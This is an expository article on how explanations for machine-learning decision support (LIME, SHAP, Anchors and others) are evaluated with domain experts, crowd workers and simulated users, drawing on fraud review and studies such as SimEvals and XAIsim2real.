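# Simulated users and domain experts in evaluating explanations for decision support

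## What makes an explanation useful, and who can test it

Decision support software gives a person a prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Fraud review at an online retailer is a typical case. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a merchant whose machine-learning model scores each card payment from 0 to 1000 for its risk of fraud. The merchant's system approves anything under 500, about 82% of payments, and declines anything over 617. A fraud analyst reviews the payments in between, along with a few that other rules flag. The analyst sees the score, the billing and shipping addresses, the items, details of the buyer's device and the history of the card or account. The analyst then approves the payment, rejects it or passes it to a senior colleague.

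Some versions of that screen also explain the model's output with a short list of the features that raised or lowered the score. The list takes effort to build and a little time to read on every case, so the merchant has reason to ask what evidence would show that it helps.

Researchers can study the people who do the work by measuring their decisions, asking their opinion, or having them talk aloud while they decide. They can also use a simulated user, a program that takes the person's place. It may be a prediction model trained to answer the study's questions from what a participant would see (a trained-model user), or a large language model prompted to answer as a participant would (an LLM user). Simulation costs little money, but whether its results are evidence about analysts depends a good deal on what it means for an explanation to help.

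### Kinds of explanation

Explanations for decision support predate machine learning. Expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules, often printed the chain of rules behind a conclusion. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, note that non-experts found these logs hard to understand, so in many cases they were used only for debugging. The merchant's model is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, so it has no short chain of rules to print. An explanation method is a procedure that produces some other account of why a model gave its output.

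The most common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method called LIME, which makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The linear model's weights are the attributions. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the doctor sees sneezing and headache listed as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

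Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for a case and its average output, and divides that difference among the features. If the average fraud score is 300 and a payment scores 560, the features' shares add up to 260. Each feature's share is the change in the expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. TreeInterpreter works only on decision trees and forests. It follows the case down each tree and credits the change in the average prediction at each branch to the feature tested there.

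Other methods explain a prediction without scoring features. Anchors looks for a rule, such as "the account is new and the two addresses are in different countries", under which the model nearly always gives the same output whatever the remaining features are. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the prediction, such as "the payment would have passed if the address had matched". Some systems retrieve similar past cases, with their outcomes, and leave the comparison to the user.

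### Five meanings of "useful"

A researcher who calls an explanation useful may be making any of five claims, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, sorted 97 user studies by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability or the joint performance of person and model. Decision support needs a fifth category, because an explanation can also be useful in a sense that involves no person.

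That sense is predictive information, meaning what a capable learner could work out about the right answer from the displayed material. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, measure it by training a model on the same material participants would see and counting how often it answers correctly on new cases. If the feature lists for stolen cards tend to differ from those for honest customers, a trained model can pick up the difference, though an analyst in a hurry may miss it.

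A person understands a model if they have a correct picture of how it behaves. The usual test is forward simulation, in which a participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In a variant, counterfactual simulation, the participant works out what change to the input would produce a different output. Researchers can also ask people whether they feel they understand, but the results can differ from those of a test. Rong and colleagues found that explanations had positive effects on felt understanding and mixed effects on tested understanding. Forward simulation also may not be relevant to the real task. The analyst never has to guess the fraud score, since it is on the screen. Amarasinghe and colleagues make this objection to forward simulation in general, and they cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at it did not predict how well explanations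 helped people with a real task.

Task performance is how good the decisions are, measured against the true outcome or the organisation's goal. Researchers assess it by recording decisions on cases whose outcome they know, but they still have to choose a metric. Accuracy counts a missed fraud of $20 and a missed fraud of $2,000 as one error each, although the larger one matters more to a merchant. Time also matters, and an explanation that shortened each review without changing any decisions could be useful.

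Reliance, the extent to which a person follows the model's output, is easy to confuse with performance. Suppose a model recommends approval or rejection for 100 payments and is right on 80. Without an explanation, an analyst accepts 70 of the 80 good recommendations and overrules 5 of the 20 bad ones, making 75 correct decisions. With an explanation, the analyst accepts every recommendation and makes 80 correct decisions. Accuracy has risen, but the analyst has stopped catching the model's mistakes. To detect this, researchers have to measure agreement separately for correct and incorrect recommendations, because a single agreement rate would show only that reliance had risen. The habit of following a machine's advice when it is wrong is called automation bias. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit based on 3,735 instances of people working with a model, warns that current evaluation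 practice may favour explanations that encourage this bias without improving decisions.

Perceived usefulness is how helpful people say an explanation is, measured with a questionnaire or an interview. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked fraud analysts after each case to rate, on a five-point scale, their agreement that the explanation covered the relevant information, helped them decide faster and was useful for the decision. Two of those items are worded like measures of speed and performance, but the answers are opinions, which can differ from measured results. These opinions are still worth collecting, partly because an analyst who thinks the explanations are worthless will probably stop reading them.

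### What to compare with, and how sure to be

Good performance by analysts who see an explanation is weak evidence that the explanation helped unless the study also has a no-explanation control, in which participants see everything except the explanation. Researchers often use a different baseline by mistake. Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which five anaesthesiologists judged the risk of low blood oxygen from records of past operations. They did better with a system that displayed a prediction and a SHAP explanation than with their own knowledge alone. This is good evidence that the system helped, but the experiment had no condition with the prediction and no explanation, so the whole gain might have come from the prediction.

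Jesus and colleagues designed their fraud study to avoid this. Their analysts worked first with the transaction data only, then with the model's score as well, and finally with an explanation added to both. Comparing the last two stages isolates the effect of the explanation. Comparing the first and last stages answers the merchant's other question, whether to show analysts any output from the model.

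A difference between conditions can also be due to chance, especially with few participants or few cases. A confidence interval gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data; a 90% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 90% of repeated studies. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) reports scores for how well the features in an explanation matched those that fraud analysts considered important. On fraudulent transactions, TreeInterpreter averaged 2.21 (interval 2.09 to 2.37) and LIME averaged 2.05 (interval 1.95 to 2.15). The intervals overlap, so TreeInterpreter's lead is suggestive at most, though an interval for the difference itself would be a better test. On legitimate transactions the gap was much smaller, 1.28 against 1.22, but it is better established because the intervals were narrow and did not overlap. The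 intervals do not show whether a difference of 0.06 matters in practice.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed three types of evaluation, a classification that later reviews have largely adopted. In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts who make the relevant decisions professionally perform the real task. The standard example is doctors making diagnoses. Experts may also do a simpler or partial version of the task, so a study of clinicians working through old records still counts as application-grounded. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task that keeps the essence of the application. It suits general questions, such as which format people understand fastest under time pressure. Functionally-grounded evaluation has no human participants. The researcher picks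 a formal property, such as how few features an explanation contains, and uses it as a proxy for quality.

Evaluations with simulated users belong to the functionally-grounded level because no human takes part. Jesus and colleagues place attempts to simulate human behaviour there, and Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, list the "simulated user study" among methods that need no users. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier tested LIME on both simulated and human subjects.

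Simulated users fit a little awkwardly on Doshi-Velez and Kim's scale, which changes the participant and the task together and has neither people nor a real task at its bottom level. A trained model acting as the user can face the analyst's actual question about actual payments, so the task is realistic although the participant is artificial, while crowd workers on a toy problem are real people doing an artificial task. It isn't obvious which is closer to the fraud desk's work. The answer probably depends on whether the study measures predictive information, which requires no human, or reliance, which is about human habits.

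Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functional proxies, the bottom level of their scheme, most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, though they also allow them for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. The same condition applies to a simulated user's score, which is a proxy in this sense. Chen and colleagues accept the point and offer their simulations to inform human studies, not to replace them. Jesus and colleagues are more critical, objecting that simulated behaviour often rests on the developers' intuition about the problem and may diverge from reality. That objection applies most strongly to simulations whose rules the developers write by hand, and somewhat less to a model that learns from labelled cases, but in both the developers decide what the simulated user sees and what counts as a right answer.

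### How often researchers test with people

Researchers do not often test explanations with domain experts, although the published counts vary a great deal. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method at major computer science conferences. A third of them offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning examples that looked reasonable. User studies appeared in 22% of the papers, and 23% of those studies used domain experts. That is about 16 papers, or 5% of the total.

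The newest count, by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, is lower. They found user studies in 11% of 617 explainability papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model classify the papers and checked 25 of its answers by hand, with 88% agreement. Those 25 answers were drawn at random from twenty different questions, so the check is very little evidence of the model's accuracy on the user-study question. The two counts also don't show a decline, because they cover different sets of papers. Nauta and colleagues covered more conferences and counted only papers that introduced a method, and Moshkovitz and colleagues left out human-computer interaction venues, where, as they acknowledge, user studies are more common.

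Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Of 18,254 papers, they confirmed an evaluation with people in 128, or 0.7%. But this is a lower bound, because they read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", and their search terms did not include "user study", the term most researchers would use. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%, which is not far from the 11% that Moshkovitz and colleagues found. It seems fair to estimate that about one in ten papers presenting explanation methods, and perhaps one in five at some venues, evaluates them with people.

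Cost is the most likely reason that few studies test explanations with domain experts. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, on anecdotal evidence, that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive. The expense is greatest when the participants are professionals employed by a bank or a hospital, so many studies recruit substitutes. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) describes recruiting from online panels as common and classes only 7% of the studies in its sample as driven by a specific application domain. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviews 121 studies with people, of which 35 reported domain experts as participants and 81 had fewer than 100 participants of any kind.

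Existing studies often lack the controls that would make them informative. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainability papers with user studies and found that most had no baseline comparison and no placebo explanation (a meaningless one, used to check whether people respond to the mere presence of an explanation). Most were also remote from real users and settings. Medical studies do better at recruiting relevant participants. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), all but seven of the studies primarily involved people with formal medical knowledge, including students. The average study had 34.5 participants, and samples of that size can produce wide confidence intervals. *Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts*, a survey of studies with medical practitioners, reports that researchers seldom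 test their results for statistical significance and draw overly optimistic conclusions as a result.

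## Training a prediction model to stand in for the user

A merchant choosing between LIME, SHAP and no explanation could have a few dozen analysts work through cases under each condition. A cheaper first step is to train one simulated user for each condition and see which gets the most cases right. Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a general procedure called SimEvals. In most later work on trained-model users, researchers build on this procedure or dispute it.

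Before SimEvals, researchers usually wrote the behaviour of simulated users by hand. When Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed Anchors in 2018, they compared a simulated user who applies a rule whenever its conditions hold with one who applies LIME's linear model to any case close enough to the one explained. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues instead trained a student model to imitate a teacher model. They measured the value of explanations by how much better the student imitated the teacher when it had them during training. Chen and colleagues point out that this set-up did not try to mirror a study with people, and that its results differed considerably from those of the human study in the same paper. SimEvals also trains a model, but gives it the information a participant in a human study would get.

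### The procedure

The researcher first fixes three things that every condition shares: a dataset, a type of prediction model for the explanations to explain (the base model), and a rule that supplies the correct answer to each question in the study. The rule determines what the study tests. In the merchant's case, if the correct answer is whether the payment turned out to be fraudulent, the study tests whether the explanations help with the analyst's job. If the correct answer is the score that the base model gave, the study tests whether they help with understanding the model.

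The next step is to build the observations, each of which holds the information a participant would see for one question, converted to numbers. If the explanation is a feature attribution, a case with ten features becomes twenty numbers, the ten feature values followed by their attribution scores. An Anchors rule becomes a lower and an upper limit for each numerical feature. The conversion leaves out colour, layout and wording, so they cannot affect the simulation's results.

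The researcher then trains a separate model for each explanation method, and another for the no-explanation control, on observations paired with correct answers. This training corresponds to the practice round in a human study. The model learns whatever pattern predicts the answer, so the researcher doesn't have to specify how a user should read a SHAP score. This is the main advantage over simulations with hand-written rules.

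Finally, each trained model answers questions about new cases (250 in these experiments), and the researcher compares the models' accuracy. Chen and colleagues advise looking only for statistically significant differences between conditions. They warn against using a model's accuracy to predict how accurate people will be.

### Inputs and answers in three tasks

Here x is a case, f(x) is the base model's output on it, and E(x, f) is the explanation of that output. Chen and colleagues set up three tasks, which differ in what the observation includes and what counts as the answer.

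In forward simulation, the model standing in for the user receives an input x and an explanation E(x, f), and is trained to predict f(x), the base model's output. The base model predicts from census records whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The control receives only x, without the explanation.

In the counterfactual reasoning task, the simulated user receives an input x, the base model's output f(x) and the explanation E(x, f). It predicts whether the output would rise if one feature increased and the others stayed the same. Human participants saw a piece of furniture's height, length and price, and had to say whether a longer item would cost more. In the explanation conditions, they also saw an importance score for each measurement. In the artificial data, the price of some items rises with length up to a turning point and then falls, while the price of others falls and then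 rises. The turning point also varies, and the researchers trained a separate base model for each of 10,000 items. With a single base model, the simulated user could have memorised where the price rises and not needed an explanation.

The data-bugs task is to decide whether a base model's training data contained a particular error. Because the question is about the model as a whole, each observation contains a set of cases, each with its x, f(x) and E(x, f). In the main version, some high earners' ages were missing and were replaced with the average age, 38. Chen and colleagues took the task from an interview study of data scientists by Kaur and colleagues.

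### Simulated and human accuracy

The human figures for forward simulation come from an experiment by Hase and Bansal, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). For the other two tasks, Chen and colleagues ran their own studies with crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each study had 80 participants, 20 per condition, who answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it. GAM in the table is a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so each feature's contribution can serve directly as its attribution.

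| Task | Material shown | Trained-model user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Data bugs | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
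| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | Prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

The trained-model user's scores rank the materials in broadly the same order as people's scores, and in every task the same material produced the best results for both. However, the simulated scores are between 12 and 36 points higher.

The agreement on forward simulation is a little weaker than it looks, because Hase and Bansal compared each explanation only with the control. The gain was statistically significant for LIME (p = 0.014) but not for Anchors (p = 0.234). The human data therefore support LIME over no explanation, but provide little evidence about whether LIME beats Anchors.

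LIME's perfect score came partly from what Hase and Bansal displayed alongside its weights. The display included the prediction of LIME's own linear model, which approximates f(x) and therefore the answer. When Chen and colleagues kept only the weights, accuracy fell to 96.3% with 1,000 training examples. With 100 examples it was 91.8%, slightly below the 94.7% for Anchors. The simulation was right to include the extra information because participants saw it too. But the score in this row depends on that particular display, so it would be a mistake to credit the whole margin to LIME as a method.

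Counterfactual reasoning is the more convincing success, because the researchers had reason to expect LIME to do well there. LIME fits a straight line to the base model's behaviour near the item, so the sign of the weight for length shows which way the price moves as length grows, which is what the user has to predict. A SHAP score instead shows how far the item's length pushes its price from the average. An item just past the length at which the price peaks can have a large positive score for length, even though making it longer would lower the price. The trained-model user reached 92.9% with LIME after only four examples. People varied much more, with a standard deviation of 28 points, apparently because many worked out how to use the weights and others never did.

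Below LIME, the trained-model user did best with SHAP, then GAM, then no explanation, while people showed the reverse order. None of those differences among people was significant, so the two results do not clearly contradict each other. Still, small simulated gaps deserve little weight, because a researcher who chose SHAP over no explanation for its simulated lead of under five points would have found no support for that choice in the human results. The human interval for SHAP runs from about 35% to 48%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the SHAP scores may have misled some participants.

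In the data-bugs task, the simulation also helped decide how many cases to show at once. With SHAP explanations, the trained-model user scored 63.2% when given one case per question, 84.0% with ten and 99.8% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues therefore showed participants the explanations of 1,000 cases together, as scatter plots. If they had shown only a few, they might have concluded that people cannot use SHAP for this task, when the problem was that so few cases contain too little information. Part of any difference between the GAM result and the others could come from the base model, because a GAM explanation describes a base model that is itself a GAM, while the other conditions explained a different type of model.

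None of this involved professionals making decisions in their own field. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* has since applied the procedure to fraud review.

### Where the ranking depends on the set-up

Results can depend on which model stands in for the user and how many examples it is trained on. Chen and colleagues used a small neural network in their main experiments and repeated the counterfactual task with LightGBM, which builds many decision trees in sequence. With 16 training examples, LightGBM scored 48% in every condition. With 64, it scored 99.6% with LIME and stayed at chance in every other condition. The identical scores at 16 examples suggest that the models were predicting the same answer for every question, probably because a default setting stops LightGBM from splitting very small samples. Someone who had run only the 16-example LightGBM test would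 have rejected LIME, the one explanation that helped people.

Training the model on more examples is not obviously better, since no participant studies 1,000 of them. With 16 examples, about as many as people had, the neural network scored 94.5% with LIME, 55.6% with no explanation, 53.5% with GAM and 52.5% with SHAP. The four conditions ranked in the same order for people, but the network's last three scores are too close together for this to mean much.

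The data-bugs results depend more on the choice of model. The neural network for this task encodes each case separately and adds the encodings together, which suits the task because the order of the cases doesn't matter. A variant that concatenated the encodings reached only 57.9% with SHAP on the same amount of data, and needed 4.5 times as much to reach 99.5%. LightGBM did poorly on this task.

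The results also depended on the severity of the bug. Kaur and colleagues had described corrupting 10% of the high earners' records, but Chen and colleagues found that corrupting 30% gave plots more like the published ones. At 30%, SHAP and GAM both score 100%. At 10%, GAM averages 75.2%, with large swings between runs. At 5%, it scores 58.7%, slightly below LIME's 60.9%.

A low score can therefore mean that the material contains nothing useful or that this learner failed to find it. The two can be hard to tell apart, as in an experiment on detecting whether a classifier of dog breeds had learned from wrongly labelled photographs. The explanations were saliency maps, which shade each pixel by its contribution to the prediction. A network given the photograph and the classifier's prediction scored above 95%. A network given the photograph and a saliency map scored between 50% and 65%, and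 changing its architecture did not help. This fits an earlier human study by Adebayo and colleagues, whose participants relied mostly on the prediction rather than the map. The researchers also inspected the maps and saw no obvious sign of the labelling errors, so the maps probably were uninformative. But the second network did not receive the prediction, so the experiment does not show whether a map helps a user who already has the prediction.

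In pilot studies for the furniture task, participants struggled when items had three or more features, so the final study used two. The researchers therefore found the close match between simulated and human rankings on a task they had simplified so that people could do it. A fraud analyst's screen has many more features, and a trained model can often use extra ones that would overwhelm a person.

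The wording of the instructions also mattered. The first version said that a positive importance score meant the measurement contributed to a high price. Many pilot participants took this to mean that a longer item would cost more whenever length had a positive score, and several said they were following the strategy in the instructions. Chen and colleagues replaced the definition with a vaguer one so that people would learn from feedback. The trained-model user gets the same numbers under either version, so it could not have revealed the problem. The participants' interpretation gives the right answer for LIME, whose weights do behave that way, but is unreliable for SHAP. This may partly explain LIME's lead among people.

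### A simpler simulated user with limited attention

Even a reliable ranking of methods does not show why one performed best. LIME performed best for counterfactual questions in SimEvals, while Hase and Bansal's participants did better on their counterfactual questions with a different method, and researchers can't tell from either result what to expect on a new task. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, addressed this problem by simulating the effect of an explanation's properties. Their framework, XAIsim2real, constructs feature attributions with chosen properties, tests them on a simulated user, and then tests the promising ones with people.

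They varied three properties. Take w to be the list of scores that explains case x.

- An explanation is sparse if few of the scores in w differ from zero.
- It is faithful if multiplying each feature value by its score and adding the results reproduces the base model's output, for x and for cases near it. When the output is a number, the measure of unfaithfulness is the average of (f(x′) − x′·w)² over nearby cases x′.
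- It is robust if similar cases get similar scores. The measure here is the largest value of ‖w − w′‖ / ‖x − x′‖ among cases within a set distance of x, where w′ explains x′, and a lower value means a more robust explanation.

These properties conflict when the base model is complicated. If a model depends a little on every input, a sparse explanation has to leave some inputs out. Nofshin and colleagues wrote their base models as formulas so that such conflicts would arise, and produced four types of explanation: faithful only, sparse, robust, and both sparse and robust. The last three were as faithful as their other properties allowed.

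The simulated user is a decision tree at most two levels deep, trained on ten examples, with its inputs rounded to one significant figure. A person can read a tree this small and see how it reached an answer, which is hard with SimEvals' neural network. The tree also makes the researchers' assumptions about people explicit. Its depth represents how complicated a strategy someone could learn in one session, and the rounding represents how people shorten long numbers.

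The three tasks differ in inputs and answers as follows.

| Task | Inputs | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden features | x, w and f(x) | Whether the output depended on a feature that the model may not use |
| Counterfactual simulation | x, w, f(x) and a change to one feature | Whether the output would go down, or else rise or stay the same |
| Forward simulation | x, w and the weighted sum x·w | f(x) |

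The researchers model limited attention in forward simulation, where someone using feature attributions to predict an output has to multiply each value by its score and add up the products. The tree with an unlimited budget receives the full sum, while the tree with a limited budget receives a partial sum that uses only the two largest scores, as if the user had ignored the rest. This limit is a guess about what busy people do, and the researchers did not measure it, but readers can at least see the guess and dispute it.

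In the simulations, faithful explanations worked best for finding forbidden features, because even a small dependence counts and a sparse explanation may omit it. Robust explanations worked best for counterfactual simulation. The base model in that task combined a steady trend with small ripples, and a faithful explanation described the ripple at x even though the answer depended mostly on the trend. For forward simulation, faithful and sparse explanations did equally well with an unlimited budget, and sparse ones did best with a limited budget.

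Nofshin and colleagues tested these predictions online by asking people to give imaginary medical care to aliens, a task nobody has prior knowledge of. They recruited 287 participants, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving a median of ten per condition. Everyone studied ten solved examples, wrote down a strategy and answered 30 questions. One group did forward simulation under a time limit, to imitate the limited budget.

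The simulation had predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanation types, and seven were statistically significant among all participants. All three predictions for forbidden features held, but none of the five under time pressure did. No significant difference among participants was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. When the researchers kept only the better-scoring half of participants in each condition, 13 of the 17 predictions held.

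In some conditions, the scores formed two clusters, one near 30 correct and the other near 15, the score expected from guessing. The better half may have fitted so well because the tree resembles a participant who has found a way to use the explanation, which many participants had not done. Nofshin and colleagues suggest simulating the two groups with different learning models. This simulation does not predict the size of the guessing group, which would matter to the merchant as much as the ranking among the higher scorers.

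The 13 out of 17 should be read cautiously because the researchers selected participants by the same scores that they then compared. This narrowed the spread within each group, which makes differences easier to declare significant, and left about five people per condition. The researchers also chose conditions in which the simulation predicted clear differences, and chose test questions partly by how the tree had answered them, although the tree got a third of the questions wrong with the supposedly best explanation. But with such small groups, the seven confirmed differences probably understate the agreement, since some of the other ten may be real effects that the study could not detect.

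According to their written strategies, participants given robust explanations often succeeded at counterfactual simulation without using them. The scores were the same for every alien, so participants could stop reading them and work out from the solved examples how each measurement affected the risk. The simulation had picked the right explanation type, but people seem to have benefited partly because that type was easy to ignore. People did better than the tree on forbidden features because they checked whether the forbidden feature's score was exactly zero. The tree used a higher cut-off, which separated its ten examples equally well but failed on some test cases.

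### Developments since 2025

SimEvals and XAIsim2real established the use of a trained model in place of the user to screen explanations. Since 2025, researchers have developed the idea in different ways, including replacing the trained model with a prompted one. *ConSim* (2025) has large language models predict a classifier's output from concept-based explanations, which allows far more conditions than a human study could cover. It presents the results as an approximation that can motivate human studies. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) repeated and extended those experiments and proposes that such models often answer from what they already know about the task rather than from the explanation. A model trained from scratch on the study's own examples has much less prior knowledge to use.

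The original approach is still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) trains one simulated user for each type of explanation and another without explanations. It scores each type by how much more accurately its simulated user predicts the original model's outputs than the one trained without explanations. It justifies this by an established positive correlation between such scores and people's judgements of usefulness, and cites Pruthi and colleagues for the use of a model as a surrogate. This justification seems too confident, given how far the human and automated results diverged in Pruthi and colleagues' own work. The simulated user also has the same architecture as the language model it predicts, so it is hardly a neutral stand-in for a person.

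In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tried to make the simulated user reason more like a human. They first had 20 students think aloud while predicting a model's outputs. All the students who saw signed feature attributions ended up roughly adding the bars for each side. The researchers then wrote this and other strategies into a simulated user with an imperfect memory, and fitted it to the answers of 335 online participants. For comparison, they trained decision trees, neural networks and nearest-neighbour models (which copy the answers to the most similar past cases) on the ten examples each participant had studied, and tuned the models' settings to that participant's answers.

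The cognitive model predicted individual answers better than the trained models did. With feature attributions, it gave the participant's actual answer a typical probability of about 73%, against 65% for the neural network, the best of the trained models. But the cognitive model also has more adjustable parameters, and on a measure that penalises them, the neural network and the nearest-neighbour model did better with feature attributions. The cognitive model still did best in the other conditions.

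When attributions were shown, all the trained models were less accurate than people, which may be the more important result for anyone using SimEvals. Perhaps ten examples are too few for the models to learn that the scores should be added up, which people seem to work out quickly. In Chen and colleagues' main results, the trained model was more accurate than people in every condition, so a trained model can do better or worse than people depending on the task and the amount of training. Bin Rawshan and colleagues still require studies with real users before anyone draws firm conclusions, including from their own model.

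SimEvals is awkward to apply to explanations that describe a model's behaviour in general. In a companion study, *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 participants learned to predict a model from an explanation of this kind, either a decision tree or a set of weights. The explanation is the same for every case, so adding it to each observation gives a trained model nothing that varies with the answer. Chen and colleagues had suggested using a different base model for each observation, which makes the explanation vary, but people usually get to know one system over many cases. Bin Rawshan and colleagues reported that the explanation was difficult to fit into this kind of learner, and they compared their cognitive model with simpler baselines instead. Once the cognitive model was fitted to the participants' answers, its accuracy across conditions correlated with theirs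 at 0.91 for forward simulation and 0.72 for counterfactual questions.

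## What a simulated user's score can prove

Suppose the merchant trains one simulated user on transactions with SHAP scores and another on transactions alone, and the first is ten points more accurate. Whether the analysts would see a similar gain depends on what the explanation reveals, what they already know and how they use it. Decision theory separates these factors using a quantity called the value of information.

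### The value of an explanation

The value of an explanation is the best expected payoff with it minus the best expected payoff without it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, built an evaluation method on this definition. It requires a set of actions, a set of possible states of the world (here, fraud or no fraud), a payoff u(a, s) for taking action a in state s, and the joint probabilities of the states and the material on display. If V is that material, the best expected payoff with it is

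R(V) = E_v [ max_a E[ u(a, s) | v ] ].

R(V) is the average payoff of someone who sees V, works out how likely each state is, and takes the best action. Someone who sees nothing must take the same action in every case, and the best such action earns an average of R(∅) = max_a E[u(a, s)]. The value of V is R(V) − R(∅).

Suppose that 60% of flagged transactions are fraudulent and each correct decision earns one point. An analyst with no other information should reject everything and will average 0.6 points. An explanation then splits the transactions into two equal halves, one 90% fraudulent and the other 30%. The analyst should now reject everything in the first half, which will be correct 90% of the time, and approve everything in the second, which will be correct 70% of the time. The average rises to 0.8, so the explanation is worth 0.2 points per transaction.

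That figure describes an ideal user. Other analysts with the same explanation would do differently.

| Analyst | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal user with no other information | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Already reads the same split from the transaction | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Uses the explanation on half the cases, rejects the rest | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Guesses without the explanation, uses it fully | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
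| Reads the explanation backwards | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The analyst who gains nothing may be the most skilled of the five. If the explanation only points to mismatched addresses, and the analyst always checks addresses, it adds nothing. The analyst who guesses gains more than the explanation is worth, because rejecting everything would already have earned more than guessing. Guo and colleagues regard a result like this as a sign of poor task design, since telling participants the base rate alone could have improved their decisions.

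The value of an explanation also depends on the payoff. If the two halves were 65% and 55% fraudulent, the analyst should still reject both, so the split would add no value at one point per correct decision. But if rejecting an honest customer were one and a half times as bad as missing a fraud, the analyst should reject only when the chance of fraud is above 60%. The split would then be useful, because the analyst should reject one half and accept the other. Scoring a simulated user on accuracy would not show this benefit. When nobody can settle the payoff, Guo and colleagues recommend calculating the value for every possible threshold. An explanation that does at least as well as another at every threshold does at least as well under any payoff.

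*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also gives a way to estimate how much a signal adds to what people already know. The researcher collects people's unaided decisions, then trains one model to predict the outcome from those decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions plus the signal. The signal's added value is the difference in payoff between choosing actions with the second model's probabilities and choosing them with the first's. A small difference means either that the signal is irrelevant or that people have already used it. In an experiment with crowd workers, predictions with more added value improved decisions more. Decisions also improved more when the researchers displayed ordinary SHAP alongside a variant designed to show which features contribute to the added value. The method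 needs human decisions, though, so a simulation without them cannot distinguish the first analyst in the table from the second.

### Why an ideal agent gains nothing

LIME and SHAP calculate an explanation from the input x and the model. Guo and colleagues prove that this adds nothing for an ideal agent who already has the input and the prediction ŷ. Write the explanation as z = E(x, ŷ). Each pair (x, ŷ) produces only one z, so adding z leaves the probabilities as they were:

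p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ).

The agent therefore takes the same action and earns the same payoff. The prediction is likewise redundant for an ideal agent who sees all the model's inputs. LIME uses some random sampling, but the randomness is unrelated to whether the transaction is fraudulent, so it doesn't change the conclusion. Guo and colleagues infer that anyone who offers people an explanation is assuming that those people are not ideal agents.

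The proof requires the agent to have all the information that went into the explanation. If the merchant's model used a feature missing from the analyst's screen, such as how many accounts had shared a device, its attribution would give even an ideal agent new information. Similarly, in the SimEvals furniture task, the simulated user could not see each item's base model, and LIME's weights supplied information about it. Forward simulation, by contrast, had a single base model, and a good enough learner could have worked out its outputs from the census records. Without explanations, the simulated user's accuracy rose from 82.3% with 16 training examples to 88.7% with 1,000, and in principle it could have kept rising to 100%.

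If the fraud desk has one model and the screen shows all the model's inputs, any simulated gain from an explanation depends on the limits of the simulated user, such as the size of its network or the number of training examples. The gain can still be meaningful, because people have limits too and explanations are supposed to save them work. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) formalises this idea by measuring information relative to the prediction methods available to the observer. In that theory, decrypting a message creates usable information for someone who could not break the cipher, even though the encrypted text already contained all the information. For an observer without limits, the measure reduces to mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

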